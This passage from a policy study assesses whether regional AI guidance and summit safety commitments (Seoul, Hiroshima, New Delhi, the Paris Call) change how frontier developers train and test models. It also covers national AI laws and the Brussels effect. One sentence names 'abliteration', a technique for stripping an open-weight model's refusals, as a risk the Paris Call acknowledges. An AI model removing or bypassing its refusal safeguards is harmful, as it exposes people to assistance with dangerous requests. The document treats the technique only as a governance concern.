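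For the three regional organisations, q is low because the threat has to come from member governments, and ASEAN's members chose a guide partly to avoid European-style regulation. The White House, by contrast, is considering whether to give its voluntary accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* records that Google and Meta both signed that accord. Six weeks later, neither signed a French-led text on much the same subjects. This is what one would expect from Natorski's argument, but the companies' reasons are not public, and the two texts also differ in content.

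### Customers and insurers

A bank can add a question to its purchasing form, and the supplier will answer because a contract depends on it. A single small buyer has little effect on a frontier developer, so many buyers have to ask for the same thing, and they need another supplier to turn to. The 2024 ASEAN guide partly meets this condition by advising deployers. But buyers have no common questionnaire. Few have a reason to insist on answers, although a financial supervisor could give banks such a reason.

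Insurers could apply similar pressure by charging less to companies that meet a standard, or by refusing to cover those that don't. To do this, they need evidence that compliance reduces claims. They can't base prices on compliance with a guide that has no required test or passing score.

Ball's own proposal is a strong version of this incentive. Developers could opt in to oversight by government-authorised private bodies, which would check whether the developers meet a heightened standard of care. In return, the developers would gain protection from lawsuits over harm customers cause by misusing their models. The scheme is voluntary, but the reward comes from a legislature's power to limit what people can sue for. ASEAN, the African Union and the OAS could recommend such a bargain to their members, but the guides do not offer one.

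### The Hiroshima code: published answers to a questionnaire

The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, during Japan's presidency. Its eleven actions include identifying and reducing risks before and after release. Because the United States belongs to the G7, the code reached American companies with their own government's support. Companies take part by reporting to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, rather than by signing the code. Under a framework that the OECD launched in February 2025, they fill in a questionnaire covering matters such as risk assessment, security and governance, and the OECD publishes the answers.

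Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that pledged to complete the first round. A 2025 OECD review, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covered submissions from 20 organisations, most of them well short of the frontier. The submissions are self-reported, and they show that large developers will fill in a detailed form when the law does not require it. They have no baseline from before the code, so they cannot show that anyone changed how they trained or tested a model.

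Outside reviewers have focused on the quality of the answers. The Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research and advocacy organisations, launched a joint review of the framework in January 2026. At the launch, Elham Tabassi of Brookings called such reporting a "credible mechanism for demonstrating responsible AI practice" (Brookings 2026, event transcript). According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the review set out how to strengthen the framework and improve the quality of disclosures, and work on a second version was due to take up some of its recommendations.

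An update followed in May 2026, alongside a meeting of G7 technology ministers. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that the leaders' texts that summer did not mention the process. If heads of government stop mentioning a code, companies have less reason to think anyone important will notice a thin or missing report.

### The Seoul commitments: a document with a deadline

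The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more definite. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, at the second in a series of international AI summits. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists 16 original signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral AI, Samsung and the Chinese developer Zhipu. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), updated on 7 February 2025, shows that more organisations joined later, bringing the total to 20.

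AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) summarises the text as three outcomes: companies should manage severe risks effectively, hold themselves accountable for doing so, and be open with outsiders about their approach. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The frameworks were to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. According to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*, the companies also promised not to develop or deploy models whose risks they could not mitigate. This last promise covers development itself, although each company chooses its own thresholds.

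By late 2025, twelve companies had published safety frameworks. Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), using 65 criteria taken from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks on each criterion would have scored 52 percent. Nearly all lacked numerical limits on acceptable risk, and nearly all failed to specify a capability level at which the company would pause development.

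These scores measure compliance with the Seoul commitments only indirectly. The reviewers chose the criteria, so a company could keep every promise it made in Seoul and still score poorly. But the missing thresholds matter for the central promise, because a company that has not said when it would stop cannot easily break its word by continuing. Companies mostly produced the required document, which was the part of the commitment that outsiders could check quickly. Eight of the 20 signatories, including Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu, were not among the twelve.

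Developers have also kept their promises about testing unevenly. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, four leading developers agreed to open their models to government testing before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* relays a Politico report that three of them had still not given the British institute this access in late April 2024. Later that year, British and American government testers examined new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The promise produced some testing, but only after a delay, and the institute asking for access had specialist staff and government backing.

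*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a broader review by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies' public conduct against eight commitments they had made to President Biden. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. The scores probably understate security work, because they rely on public evidence and companies have good reason to keep such work private. Even so, companies that averaged just over half on promises to their own government are unlikely to do better on advice from a body they have promised nothing.

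### Did Seoul cause the frameworks?

The order of events suggests that the Seoul text described what the leading companies were already doing. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The text cannot have caused these documents, but government pressure before Seoul may have influenced them. The British government had been asking companies to publish safety policies since the autumn of 2023, and Google may have timed its document for the summit.

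The other nine frameworks came afterwards. Several, including those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, appeared in February 2025, close to the deadline. Microsoft presented its framework as a product of the Seoul commitments. If the commitment had an effect, frameworks would be expected to cluster around the agreed date, and a general trend towards safety planning explains the timing less well. Rivals' example and the coming EU rules (which later included a Code of Practice) would also have encouraged companies to write frameworks, so some of the nine might have done so within another year or two anyway.

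The companies met the deadline although the summit's hosts had lost interest in it. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* reports that organisations at the February 2025 meeting presented company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris, away from the main venue. The closing statement, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit*, only "note[s]" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits. The companies may have expected closer attention when they began writing their frameworks, or may have cared about the researchers and journalists who were tracking which companies complied.

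A published framework shapes development only when the company acts on it. Anthropic acted on its framework in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with additional safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make biological or chemical weapons. That framework, however, predates Seoul. For companies that wrote their frameworks after Seoul, the case that it shaped development depends on similar decisions about particular models, which are much harder for outsiders to observe than a publication date. The third premise therefore holds in part for Seoul. It fails for the three early frameworks and is plausible for several later ones, but only with respect to their publication.

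### New Delhi: promises that suited the companies

India obtained signatures from a wider group of companies for the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments at its AI Impact Summit in February 2026. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and four Indian developers as signatories. The companies voluntarily pledged to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems and to improve how they evaluate models across languages and cultures. The findings are due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. The Asia Group expects the companies to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima framework.

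This is the closest precedent for a regional guide, since India is a middle power and its second pledge, on testing, addresses a concern similar to ASEAN's about Southeast Asian languages. No one can independently review compliance until the companies report.

The first pledge required little new work from two of the leading signatories. Anthropic had been publishing data on how people use Claude since February 2025, and OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT use that September. The second pledge may have required more. At the summit, Anthropic announced evaluations suited to local needs, developed with the Indian organisations Karya, Digital Green and Adalat AI. It also opened an office in Bengaluru and said that India had become its second-largest market (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). A company with that many Indian users has a commercial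 reason to test its model in Indian languages, whether or not it signs a pledge.

Supporters and critics both saw the pledges as a modest start at best. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that there were "any commitments at all" and hoped they would lead to binding agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, objected that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control, which had all been discussed in the corridors. Those omissions probably help explain why so many companies signed.

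The United States endorsed the summit's broader, nonbinding declaration, although its delegate repeated that Washington would "totally reject" global governance of AI. Brookings infers that the administration may be open to voluntary cooperation while opposing binding rules. If so, a US developer that chooses to follow a foreign guide risks less opposition from its own government than one that complies with a foreign law.

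### The Paris Call: stronger subjects, fewer signatures

President Macron hosted a separate meeting on 9 November 2026 that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. That day, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten company signatories were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussion, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

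The two official lists of endorsers differ. The text remained open to new endorsements, and a day later the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and left out Sakana AI, a Japanese company. Japan's position is uncertain because Ziegler (2026) reported on 11 November, in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, that its prime minister had not signed. Canada belongs to the OAS and Sierra Leone to the African Union. Neither list includes an ASEAN member.

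Several of the developers' promises concern model development. They promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise does not cover copies of a model that other people have downloaded, because a developer cannot shut those down. The developers also acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", a technique for removing a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, which anyone can apply to an open-weight model.

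The promise on outside testing has more loopholes. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company could keep that promise without changing anything, so it is nearly useless for the third premise. The shutdown promise is better, since a company without a shutdown mechanism would have to build one. But the declaration sets no deadline for building one and does not define when a company should use it.

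Stanciuc notes the absence of shared risk limits and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call lacks enforcement power. As of early December 2026, the Call is less than a month old, so it is too early to know whether it has changed any company's conduct.

The developers that signed the declaration commit to "strict compliance" with rigorous safety standards that competent national authorities establish or recognise. If a regulator in Canada or Sierra Leone recognised a regional standard, it could cite this commitment to press the developers to follow it. They might reply that the regulator is not the competent authority for a model trained in California, and the declaration does not settle who would be right.

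### Which texts the developers cite

If regional guides had influenced frontier developers, some trace might appear in the documents that the developers sign. One such document, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists earlier efforts that laid the groundwork: the Hiroshima process, the Seoul commitments, a G7 meeting on AI at Evian, a UN Security Council meeting in September and a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". It lists no ASEAN, African Union or OAS text. The list is not presented as complete, and governments helped to write it, so the omission is only modest evidence about what companies read.

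The companies' own safety frameworks would be better evidence, but the Paris list does not show whether any of them cites a regional guide. An obvious place for such a citation would be the passage on international standards in the frameworks that California's SB 53 requires. The lack of a citation would not prove that the guides had no influence, because a developer can adopt a practice from a guide without naming the source.

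### What the regional guides lack

The summit commitments and the regional guides are all soft law, but they put a company in different positions.

| Text | Companies that accepted it | What they have to produce | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | No signatures; 20 organisations in the first OECD review | Answers to a questionnaire | The OECD publishes them; outside researchers review them |
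| Seoul, 2024 | 16, later 20 | A safety framework by February 2025 | Outside researchers |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 11 named by The Asia Group | Findings on use by the 2027 summit; better language tests | Reports through channels such as the Hiroshima framework |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Ten on the first list, nine on the second | Disclosure of risks; shutdown mechanisms; no date | No named body |
| ASEAN expanded guide, 2025 | None | Nothing with a date | No named body |

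Signatures are probably the easiest of these to obtain. In December 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft accepted the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles on human-centred AI, about two months after negotiations began. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit conference organiser, drafted them after a meeting with King Charles. The foundation could not threaten the companies with legislation or loss of market access. Google signed these principles within a month of staying out of the Paris Call, which suggests that companies look closely at what a text would require of them.

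Setting a deadline for companies to publish a document had a visible effect in Seoul, at least on those that had not already published one. It also made checking easier, because reviewers could see which companies had published and compare the documents. The Paris Call has signatures but no deadline, so it will be harder to tell when a company has not kept its word.

ASEAN could copy the more effective parts of this approach without passing any law. It could invite developers to publish their models' safety results in Thai, Vietnamese and Indonesian before a particular summit, and have the AI Safety Network compare the results. Seven large foreign developers accepted a looser version of that request in New Delhi. India, however, made the request as the host of a world summit and as one of these companies' largest markets.

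## How regional guidance becomes national law

A parliament can attach penalties to a rule, which ASEAN, the African Union and the OAS cannot do with their guidance. The first premise of the indirect route is that member states pass similar binding duties partly because of the regional guidance. By mid-2026 several members had drafted demanding AI bills, but few had passed them, and there is little evidence that the regional texts prompted the drafting.

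### The steps of hardening

Regional guidance can harden from soft law into binding law in five steps. First, ministers adopt a regional text. Second, a government writes a national strategy that takes up the text's aims. Third, a ministry or legislator drafts a bill, and fourth, the legislature passes it. Finally, officials write the detailed rules, and a regulator gets the staff and powers to enforce them. Countries can skip the strategy, or start drafting a bill before their region has agreed on anything.

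The process can stop at any step, including the last. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions. Only six were detailed rules under a parent statute, and of those, only South Korea's implemented a general AI law. They also recorded 144 public bodies with some role in governing AI. Of these, 31 are dedicated to AI, but only four of the 31 have enforcement powers, and one of those four, a Kenyan AI commissioner's office, exists only in a bill.

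Even a country that completes every step may have acted for other reasons. A drafter's citation of the regional guide would be good evidence of influence, as would distinctive wording shared by the guide and the law. If members of a region legislate no more than similar countries outside it, the regional text probably made little difference. Dates are most useful for ruling out influence, since a law written before the guide existed can't have been based on it.

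### What twenty jurisdictions have written

The most detailed evidence on national rules comes from the same study. It covers the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions: France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia; Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in the Middle East; and Australia. The researchers chose them for regional spread and partly for the languages the team could read, so the percentages describe these twenty jurisdictions, not middle powers in general.

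Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources in each jurisdiction. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI, or if its provisions addressed risks particular to such models. From each document they extracted provisions in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, evaluating models or verifying claims about them, prohibitions and the monitoring of breaches, and reporting serious incidents. A language model proposed the coding for most records, and a researcher checked each one against the original text. When a full search found nothing, the team recorded the absence as a finding.

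This produced 382 provisions and 205 confirmed absences. Of the provisions, 85 (the 22 percent mentioned earlier) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these, Brazil 18, the United Kingdom 12 and South Korea eight. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions have none of their own. These counts show where governments have written a lot but are a poor guide to strictness, because the team usually treated one section of a document as one provision, however mild or severe.

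Four of the eight jurisdictions that belong to ASEAN, the African Union or the OAS have some binding provisions: Brazil, Canada, Peru and Singapore. Chile, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa have none. Brazil's total is high, but it includes a resolution on the courts' own use of AI and another on synthetic material in election campaigns, neither of which regulates how companies train or test models.

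The study can show what these countries enacted but not whether a regional text was the reason. The team coded EU law but no text from ASEAN, the African Union or the OAS, and it recorded cross-references only between documents in its own dataset. Eight documents refer to the EU's AI Act or the law amending it. If a Kenyan bill had cited the African Union's strategy, the dataset would not include that citation.

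### Six binding provisions on evaluation, and South Korea's law

The study's findings on evaluation bear most directly on whether governments can make developers test their models. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluation across sixteen jurisdictions, but only six were in binding law. Two of the six set up institutions without requiring evaluations, a third covers checks that the European Commission carries out itself, and a fourth requires audits of AI in Brazilian courts. Only the other two, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's Framework Act of 2025, apply to the company that built the model.

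The non-binding provisions are also rather undemanding. Ninety of the 136 let an organisation assess itself, and most name a type of test without defining a passing result. "Human uplift" testing measures how much a model adds to what a person could already do, and is one of the more useful tests for judging whether the model would help someone build a weapon. It appears only twice, in the EU's code of practice and in a British document.

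The study is inconsistent about South Korea. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but its detailed findings count South Korea's Article 30 as such a duty. The detailed findings are more reliable because they identify the article, and later passages also describe South Korea's evaluation duties as binding.

A narrower version of the abstract's claim is defensible: South Korea is the only country in the sample outside the EU with a binding evaluation duty that can apply to a developer, though that duty is much weaker than the European one. The Korean duties fall on "AI business operators", which include companies that deploy AI as well as those that develop it, so the law doesn't single out model developers. Article 30 requires operators that provide "high-impact" AI only to make an effort to have it verified or certified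 beforehand. The EU requires adversarial testing from providers of the most capable models and can fine them.

Other parts of the Korean law deal more directly with large models. An enforcement decree of January 2026 sets a threshold of 10^26 training operations, ten times the EU's figure. To fall into the regulated class, a model must also be among the most advanced and meet a test of severity. In the EU, a model that passes the threshold faces stricter duties unless its provider rebuts the presumption of systemic risk. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would therefore face those duties in the EU but fall outside the Korean class.

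South Korea belongs to none of the three regional organisations and passed its law without a regional guide to turn into binding rules, so a middle power can legislate without one. A guide could still help a government with fewer specialists or less experience of regulating technology.

### Kenya and Nigeria: the timing fits

The dates below show which national texts could have followed from regional ones.

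| Country | Regional text | National text | Status on 30 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | African Union strategy, July 2024 | National strategy, 2025; AI bill, February 2026 | Bill in committee |
| Nigeria | African Union strategy, July 2024 | Digital economy bill, November 2025 | Bill in committee |
| South Africa | African Union strategy, July 2024 | Draft national AI policy | Withdrawn in April 2026 |
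| Brazil | OAS framework, 2023; OAS declaration, December 2024 | AI bill, May 2023 | Bill in committee |
| Chile | OAS framework, 2023; OAS declaration, December 2024 | AI bill, May 2024 | Bill before the legislature |
| Singapore | ASEAN guides, February 2024 and January 2025 | Generative AI framework, May 2024 | Soft law |
| Vietnam | ASEAN guides, February 2024 and January 2025 | AI law, December 2025 | In force since March 2026 |

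The strongest evidence of African Union influence comes from Kenya. The continental strategy called for national strategies and safety rules, and within 20 months Kenya had published a strategy and had a bill before its Senate. If the bill passes, companies that provide AI models will have to assess the models' risks, and a commissioner will have enforcement powers. Nigeria's bill would also impose duties on providers, and both bills would have a regulator accredit independent AI auditors.

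South Africa is harder to reconcile with this argument. It also belongs to the African Union and received the same strategy, but it withdrew its draft policy before adopting it. Schwab and colleagues found nothing in South African law or guidance that met their test. The strategy was evidently not enough on its own, and differences among the three countries, perhaps in ministers' priorities or the lobbying they face, had a large effect.

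The content of the bills also suggests other sources. For instance, the accreditation of auditors follows a model from financial and standards regulation, according to Schwab and colleagues. They also found that the twenty jurisdictions address the same subjects in similar terms and draw on a small set of international reference points. A Kenyan drafter could have taken the idea of duties on providers from the EU or the G7 without reading the African Union's strategy.

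A defender could reply that the strategy may have helped bring about the bills without serving as a template, by helping persuade ministers that AI needed a law or by giving officials a reason to ask for a budget. This is plausible, particularly for a small ministry, and it would count as influence under the counterfactual test if the bill would not otherwise exist. African Union influence on the two bills is possible but unproven, and settling the question would take drafting records or interviews with the officials involved.

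### Brazil and Chile: the bills came first

The OAS declaration of December 2024 cannot have prompted Brazil's bill or Chile's. Brazil's was introduced in the Senate 19 months earlier, and Chile's government proposed its own seven months earlier. The OAS framework on data and AI dates from 2023, but Brazil's bill grew out of a draft that a commission of jurists had delivered to the Senate in December 2022. The framework came before Chile's bill, so it could have influenced that one.

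Any contribution the OAS framework made to Chile's AI bill was much less visible than the EU's, and it did not create enough support to pass the bill. Schwab and colleagues consulted two Chilean experts. One described the government's revised bill as closely modelled on the EU's AI Act and said that universities, companies and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings. Both said that the administration that took office in March 2026 had not supported the bill, and they expected it to go no further in its present form.

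These cases also call into question the word "similar" in the premise. The regional texts place almost no demands on frontier developers, so a law copied from them would have little effect on training or testing. The bills that contain demanding duties go well beyond the regional texts, and their drafters must have found those duties elsewhere. A regional organisation could avoid this problem by writing more specific text, such as a model disclosure clause that members could insert into their own laws.

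### Southeast Asia: a law in Vietnam and a regional treaty

Vietnam has moved from soft to binding law more clearly than any other ASEAN member. Its National Assembly passed a dedicated AI law in December 2025, after both ASEAN guides were published. The law places heavier duties on higher-risk systems, much as the EU's AI Act does, whereas the ASEAN guides mostly leave organisations to judge their own risks. This structure suggests that the EU act had more influence on the law, though the drafters may have read all of these texts. Vietnam's decision also shows that ASEAN members can legislate despite the bloc's preference for light rules.

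Singapore, the only ASEAN member in the twenty-jurisdiction study, has published a great deal but made little of it compulsory. Its 13 documents contain 27 relevant provisions, many of them about voluntary testing methods for companies. Its firmest commitment on evaluation is the government's undertaking to test frontier models itself. Singapore seems to have influenced ASEAN's guidance, rather than the other way around. Its national framework served as an example for ASEAN's first guide, and its framework for generative AI came out eight months before ASEAN's guide on the same subject.

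ASEAN can also make binding law. Its member states signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026 (Cepeda, 2026, *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). Singapore's government describes it as ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It replaces a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce and enters into force on 13 May 2027, 180 days after signing. Members must also complete domestic procedures. In March, a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that the Philippines would have to ratify the agreement.

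The agreement is mainly about trade. *What is Asean's Defa, and what is in it for Singapore businesses?* (Yeo, 2026) explains that companies working in several Southeast Asian countries now face different rules in each on customer data, electronic documents and payments, and that the agreement should bring those rules closer together. The first projects may include digital payments, digital identities for businesses and electronic trade documents. A summary for British technology companies on Wired-Gov highlights a ban on import duties on digital transmissions.

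Artificial intelligence is one of many topics in ASEAN's digital economy agreement. ASEAN's announcement (2026) lists it as an emerging technology, alongside areas such as data governance, online safety and competition policy. Singapore's trade ministry said the agreement breaks new ground by addressing AI, financial technology and the protection of source code (Abu Hassan, 2026). Neither source describes a duty on companies that train models. Any such duty would have to take effect through national law, because the agreement is between states.

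Protecting source code could even work against the indirect route. In other digital trade agreements, such as the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada, similar clauses stop governments from demanding a company's source code as a condition of selling in their market, usually with exceptions for specific investigations. If ASEAN's clause is similar, a member that wanted to inspect a developer's training code before allowing a model into the country might first have to show that an exception applied. Demanding test results would be easier, since they are not code.

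This agreement grew out of earlier trade commitments, not the AI guides. Negotiations began in September 2023, five months before ministers adopted the first guide. The agreement does show that ASEAN can produce binding rules when its members expect to gain from them. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, reports hopes that it will help raise the region's digital economy to as much as $2 trillion by 2030, about double the current projection. Members would have no such obvious gain from imposing duties on frontier developers.

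Nevertheless, the agreement lets countries that are ready go ahead with a project and others join later, which could be useful for AI rules. Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said this would allow ASEAN to progress without being held to the pace of its slowest member. The same arrangement would let four or five governments adopt common disclosure duties without waiting for all eleven. Baharudin reports that Singapore intends to work on aligning approaches to AI governance when it chairs ASEAN in 2027, but the tools it has mentioned are shared toolkits and language models, not legislation.

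### When guidance has force without a statute

Some governments have obtained compliance without passing a statute. Schwab and colleagues found that formally non-binding guidance had real force in several places. These exceptions might offer regional organisations a shortcut.

Financial supervision provides the most examples. Five documents in the study concern banks and other financial firms, and none is a statute. In four of them, from Israel, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom, supervisors with enforcement powers wrote to firms they already oversee. The fifth, from India, is a committee report and lacks the same backing from a supervisor. A bank that ignores its supervisor's guidance can expect questions at the next review, and an expert told the team that a bank in the UAE would be risking its licence.

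Japan gets a similar result through purchasing. Its June 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI contains check sheets that suppliers must satisfy. Suppliers must verify a system before release and again after a major update to the underlying model. The guideline creates no legal duty, and a company that doesn't sell to the Japanese government can ignore it. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", which suggests that they also comply out of habit and a wish to stay on good terms with officials.

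In Chile, the national consumer agency recommended that businesses be open about their use of AI. Industry resisted at first, but according to another expert, chatbots on Chilean commercial websites now identify themselves as AI. This is a change in product behaviour, which would not count as shaping development, and the example rests on one person's account. The study coded what documents require, and its only evidence of actual behaviour came from a few expert interviews, so it cannot show how common such cases are.

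In the first two cases, the company depends on the body that issued the guidance, because a bank needs its licence and a supplier wants the next contract. The expert described no such dependence in the case of Chile's consumer agency, but the agency was dealing with businesses that operate in Chile and care about Chilean customers. In each case, the official body could also tell fairly easily whether a company had complied.

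ASEAN, the African Union and the OAS have no comparable relationship with a frontier developer. They don't license AI companies, inspect them or handle complaints from their customers, and they buy too little software for a lost contract to matter. A developer in San Francisco or Hangzhou can ignore a regional guide for years without having to explain itself to the organisation's secretariat. The United States government has such leverage over American developers, but the OAS does not gain it by having the United States as a member.

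National authorities could make some regional guidance binding without new legislation. A financial supervisor in Kuala Lumpur, for example, could tell banks to use only models whose developers publish the information on training data that ASEAN recommends. The banks would have good reason to comply, but Schwab and colleagues give some reason to doubt that much of the pressure would reach developers. Of 97 provisions in single-sector documents, only four call for examining the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. The enforceable provisions apply to systems already running inside a supervised organisation.

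A developer would therefore receive the supervisor's demand as a question from a customer. It could publish the information, answer Malaysian banks privately, or give up those banks as customers. It would have a reason to change how it develops AI only if the demand were for new tests or a different model.

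## The Brussels effect and whether it extends to AI models

The second premise of the indirect route is that developers respond by changing the model in every market. But a developer can answer a Malaysian bank's questions about training data without changing its model, and it may comply with a national law only in that country. The best evidence on this premise comes from the European Union, because its product rules have often changed what companies sell elsewhere and because it has begun to enforce binding duties on frontier developers.

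### Bradford's theory

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012 and set out the full theory in a 2020 book, *The Brussels Effect*. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* quotes Bradford's definition, "the EU's unilateral power to regulate global markets". In the de facto version, a company that must meet a European rule to sell in Europe finds it cheaper to meet the rule everywhere than to run two versions of its product, so the rule spreads without any other government acting. In the de jure version, other governments write similar rules into their own law. Bradford argues that the first can lead to the second, because a company that already bears the cost of a European rule worldwide has a reason to lobby its home government for the same rule, so that domestic rivals bear the cost too.

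Bradford argues that the de facto effect needs five conditions at once. The market has to be large and rich enough that companies would rather comply than leave. The regulator needs the expertise to write rules and the power to punish companies that break them. The standards have to be stringent, because a company that meets the strictest rule can usually sell in laxer places as well. The targets of the rule have to be inelastic, meaning they can't move away to escape it. Consumer markets fit this condition better than capital markets, because consumers rarely emigrate to buy a product with fewer safeguards, while investors can move capital quickly.

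The remaining condition is non-divisibility, which means that making separate versions for different markets is impractical. Sometimes the obstacle is legal. Two companies cannot merge in America and stay separate in Europe, so a European veto stops the whole merger. Sometimes it is technical, as when a farmer cannot keep genetically modified grain from mixing with the rest of the harvest. Often it is cost, because one production line is cheaper than two.

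The AI Act has so far had a modest de jure effect. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found few imitators. Peru had two AI laws along European lines, and only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025 and Brazil's has not passed, but South Korea and Vietnam now have laws that, like the Act, grade duties by risk. *The EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May written after the EU's enforcement powers began, calls the overall picture "mixed". *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like "experimentalist governance", in which regulators try different ways to reach broadly shared goals and learn from one another's results.

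The de facto effect matters more for the second premise. Each copied law reaches only one more country, and only the company can decide to change the model that everyone uses.

### Scoring the four organisations

The table scores the EU, ASEAN, the African Union and the OAS as they stood in December 2026. The scores are judgements and cover each organisation's own rules and staff, not what a single member such as Vietnam or Brazil could do.

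| Condition | EU | ASEAN | African Union | OAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market size | High: 450 million consumers, mostly well-off | Medium: about 700 million people, lower average incomes | Low to medium: about 1.5 billion people, much lower incomes | Medium: over 600 million people outside the United States |
| Regulatory capacity | Medium: strong legal powers, few evaluators | Low: no regulator, and a safety network without power to examine models | Low: the ethics board is only a proposal | Low: no body that supervises companies |
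| Stringent standards | High: a binding duty to evaluate the most capable models | Low: no required test or passing score | Low: no duty in force | Low: general aims for governments |
| Inelastic targets | High for models on sale, doubtful for testing before sale | High in principle: users cannot move, but no rule yet uses this | High in principle, for the same reason | High in principle, for the same reason |
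| Non-divisibility | Mixed: depends on the duty | Low: developers can meet most requests with local documents | Untested: review before building would be hard to confine to Africa | Low: no request that would alter a model |

Capacity is the hardest of the EU's scores to settle. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents, run its own evaluations, ask for access to models and seek fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. But its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when those powers took effect, as Stan reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is a small team for checking the work of several frontier laboratories, though far larger than any of the regional organisations has available.

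Bradford's conditions must all be met, so a low score for capacity or stringency rules out a "Jakarta effect" or an "Addis Ababa effect" for now, whatever the region's population. The members could improve both scores by enforcing the same demanding rule through their own regulators. This would not change divisibility, which depends more on the product and what the rule requires than on who wrote it. European evidence on divisibility therefore also applies to Southeast Asia, Africa and the Americas.

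### What users outside Europe gained from the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 and is the standard example of the Brussels effect in digital markets. Many states copied it. Researchers have found mixed evidence on whether companies gave their users outside Europe the same protection.

Jens Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) examined the privacy policies of American online services around the time the GDPR took effect. (The "California effect" is an older name for the spread of a strict rule beyond its territory, after the state's car emission standards.) The paper found that many services wrote separate terms for Europeans, and saw little sign that Americans had gained comparable rights. If running two privacy regimes cost more than running one, services that had to satisfy the GDPR would have offered American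 users the same terms.

Christian Peukert and colleagues, in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), tracked more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after, counting how often each site contacted outside technology companies such as advertising and tracking services. Websites cut these contacts substantially, including sites that the GDPR did not legally bind. The study does not show exactly why the change spread to those sites. Some owners may have been unsure whether the law applied to them, and some may have received a changed product from a supplier.

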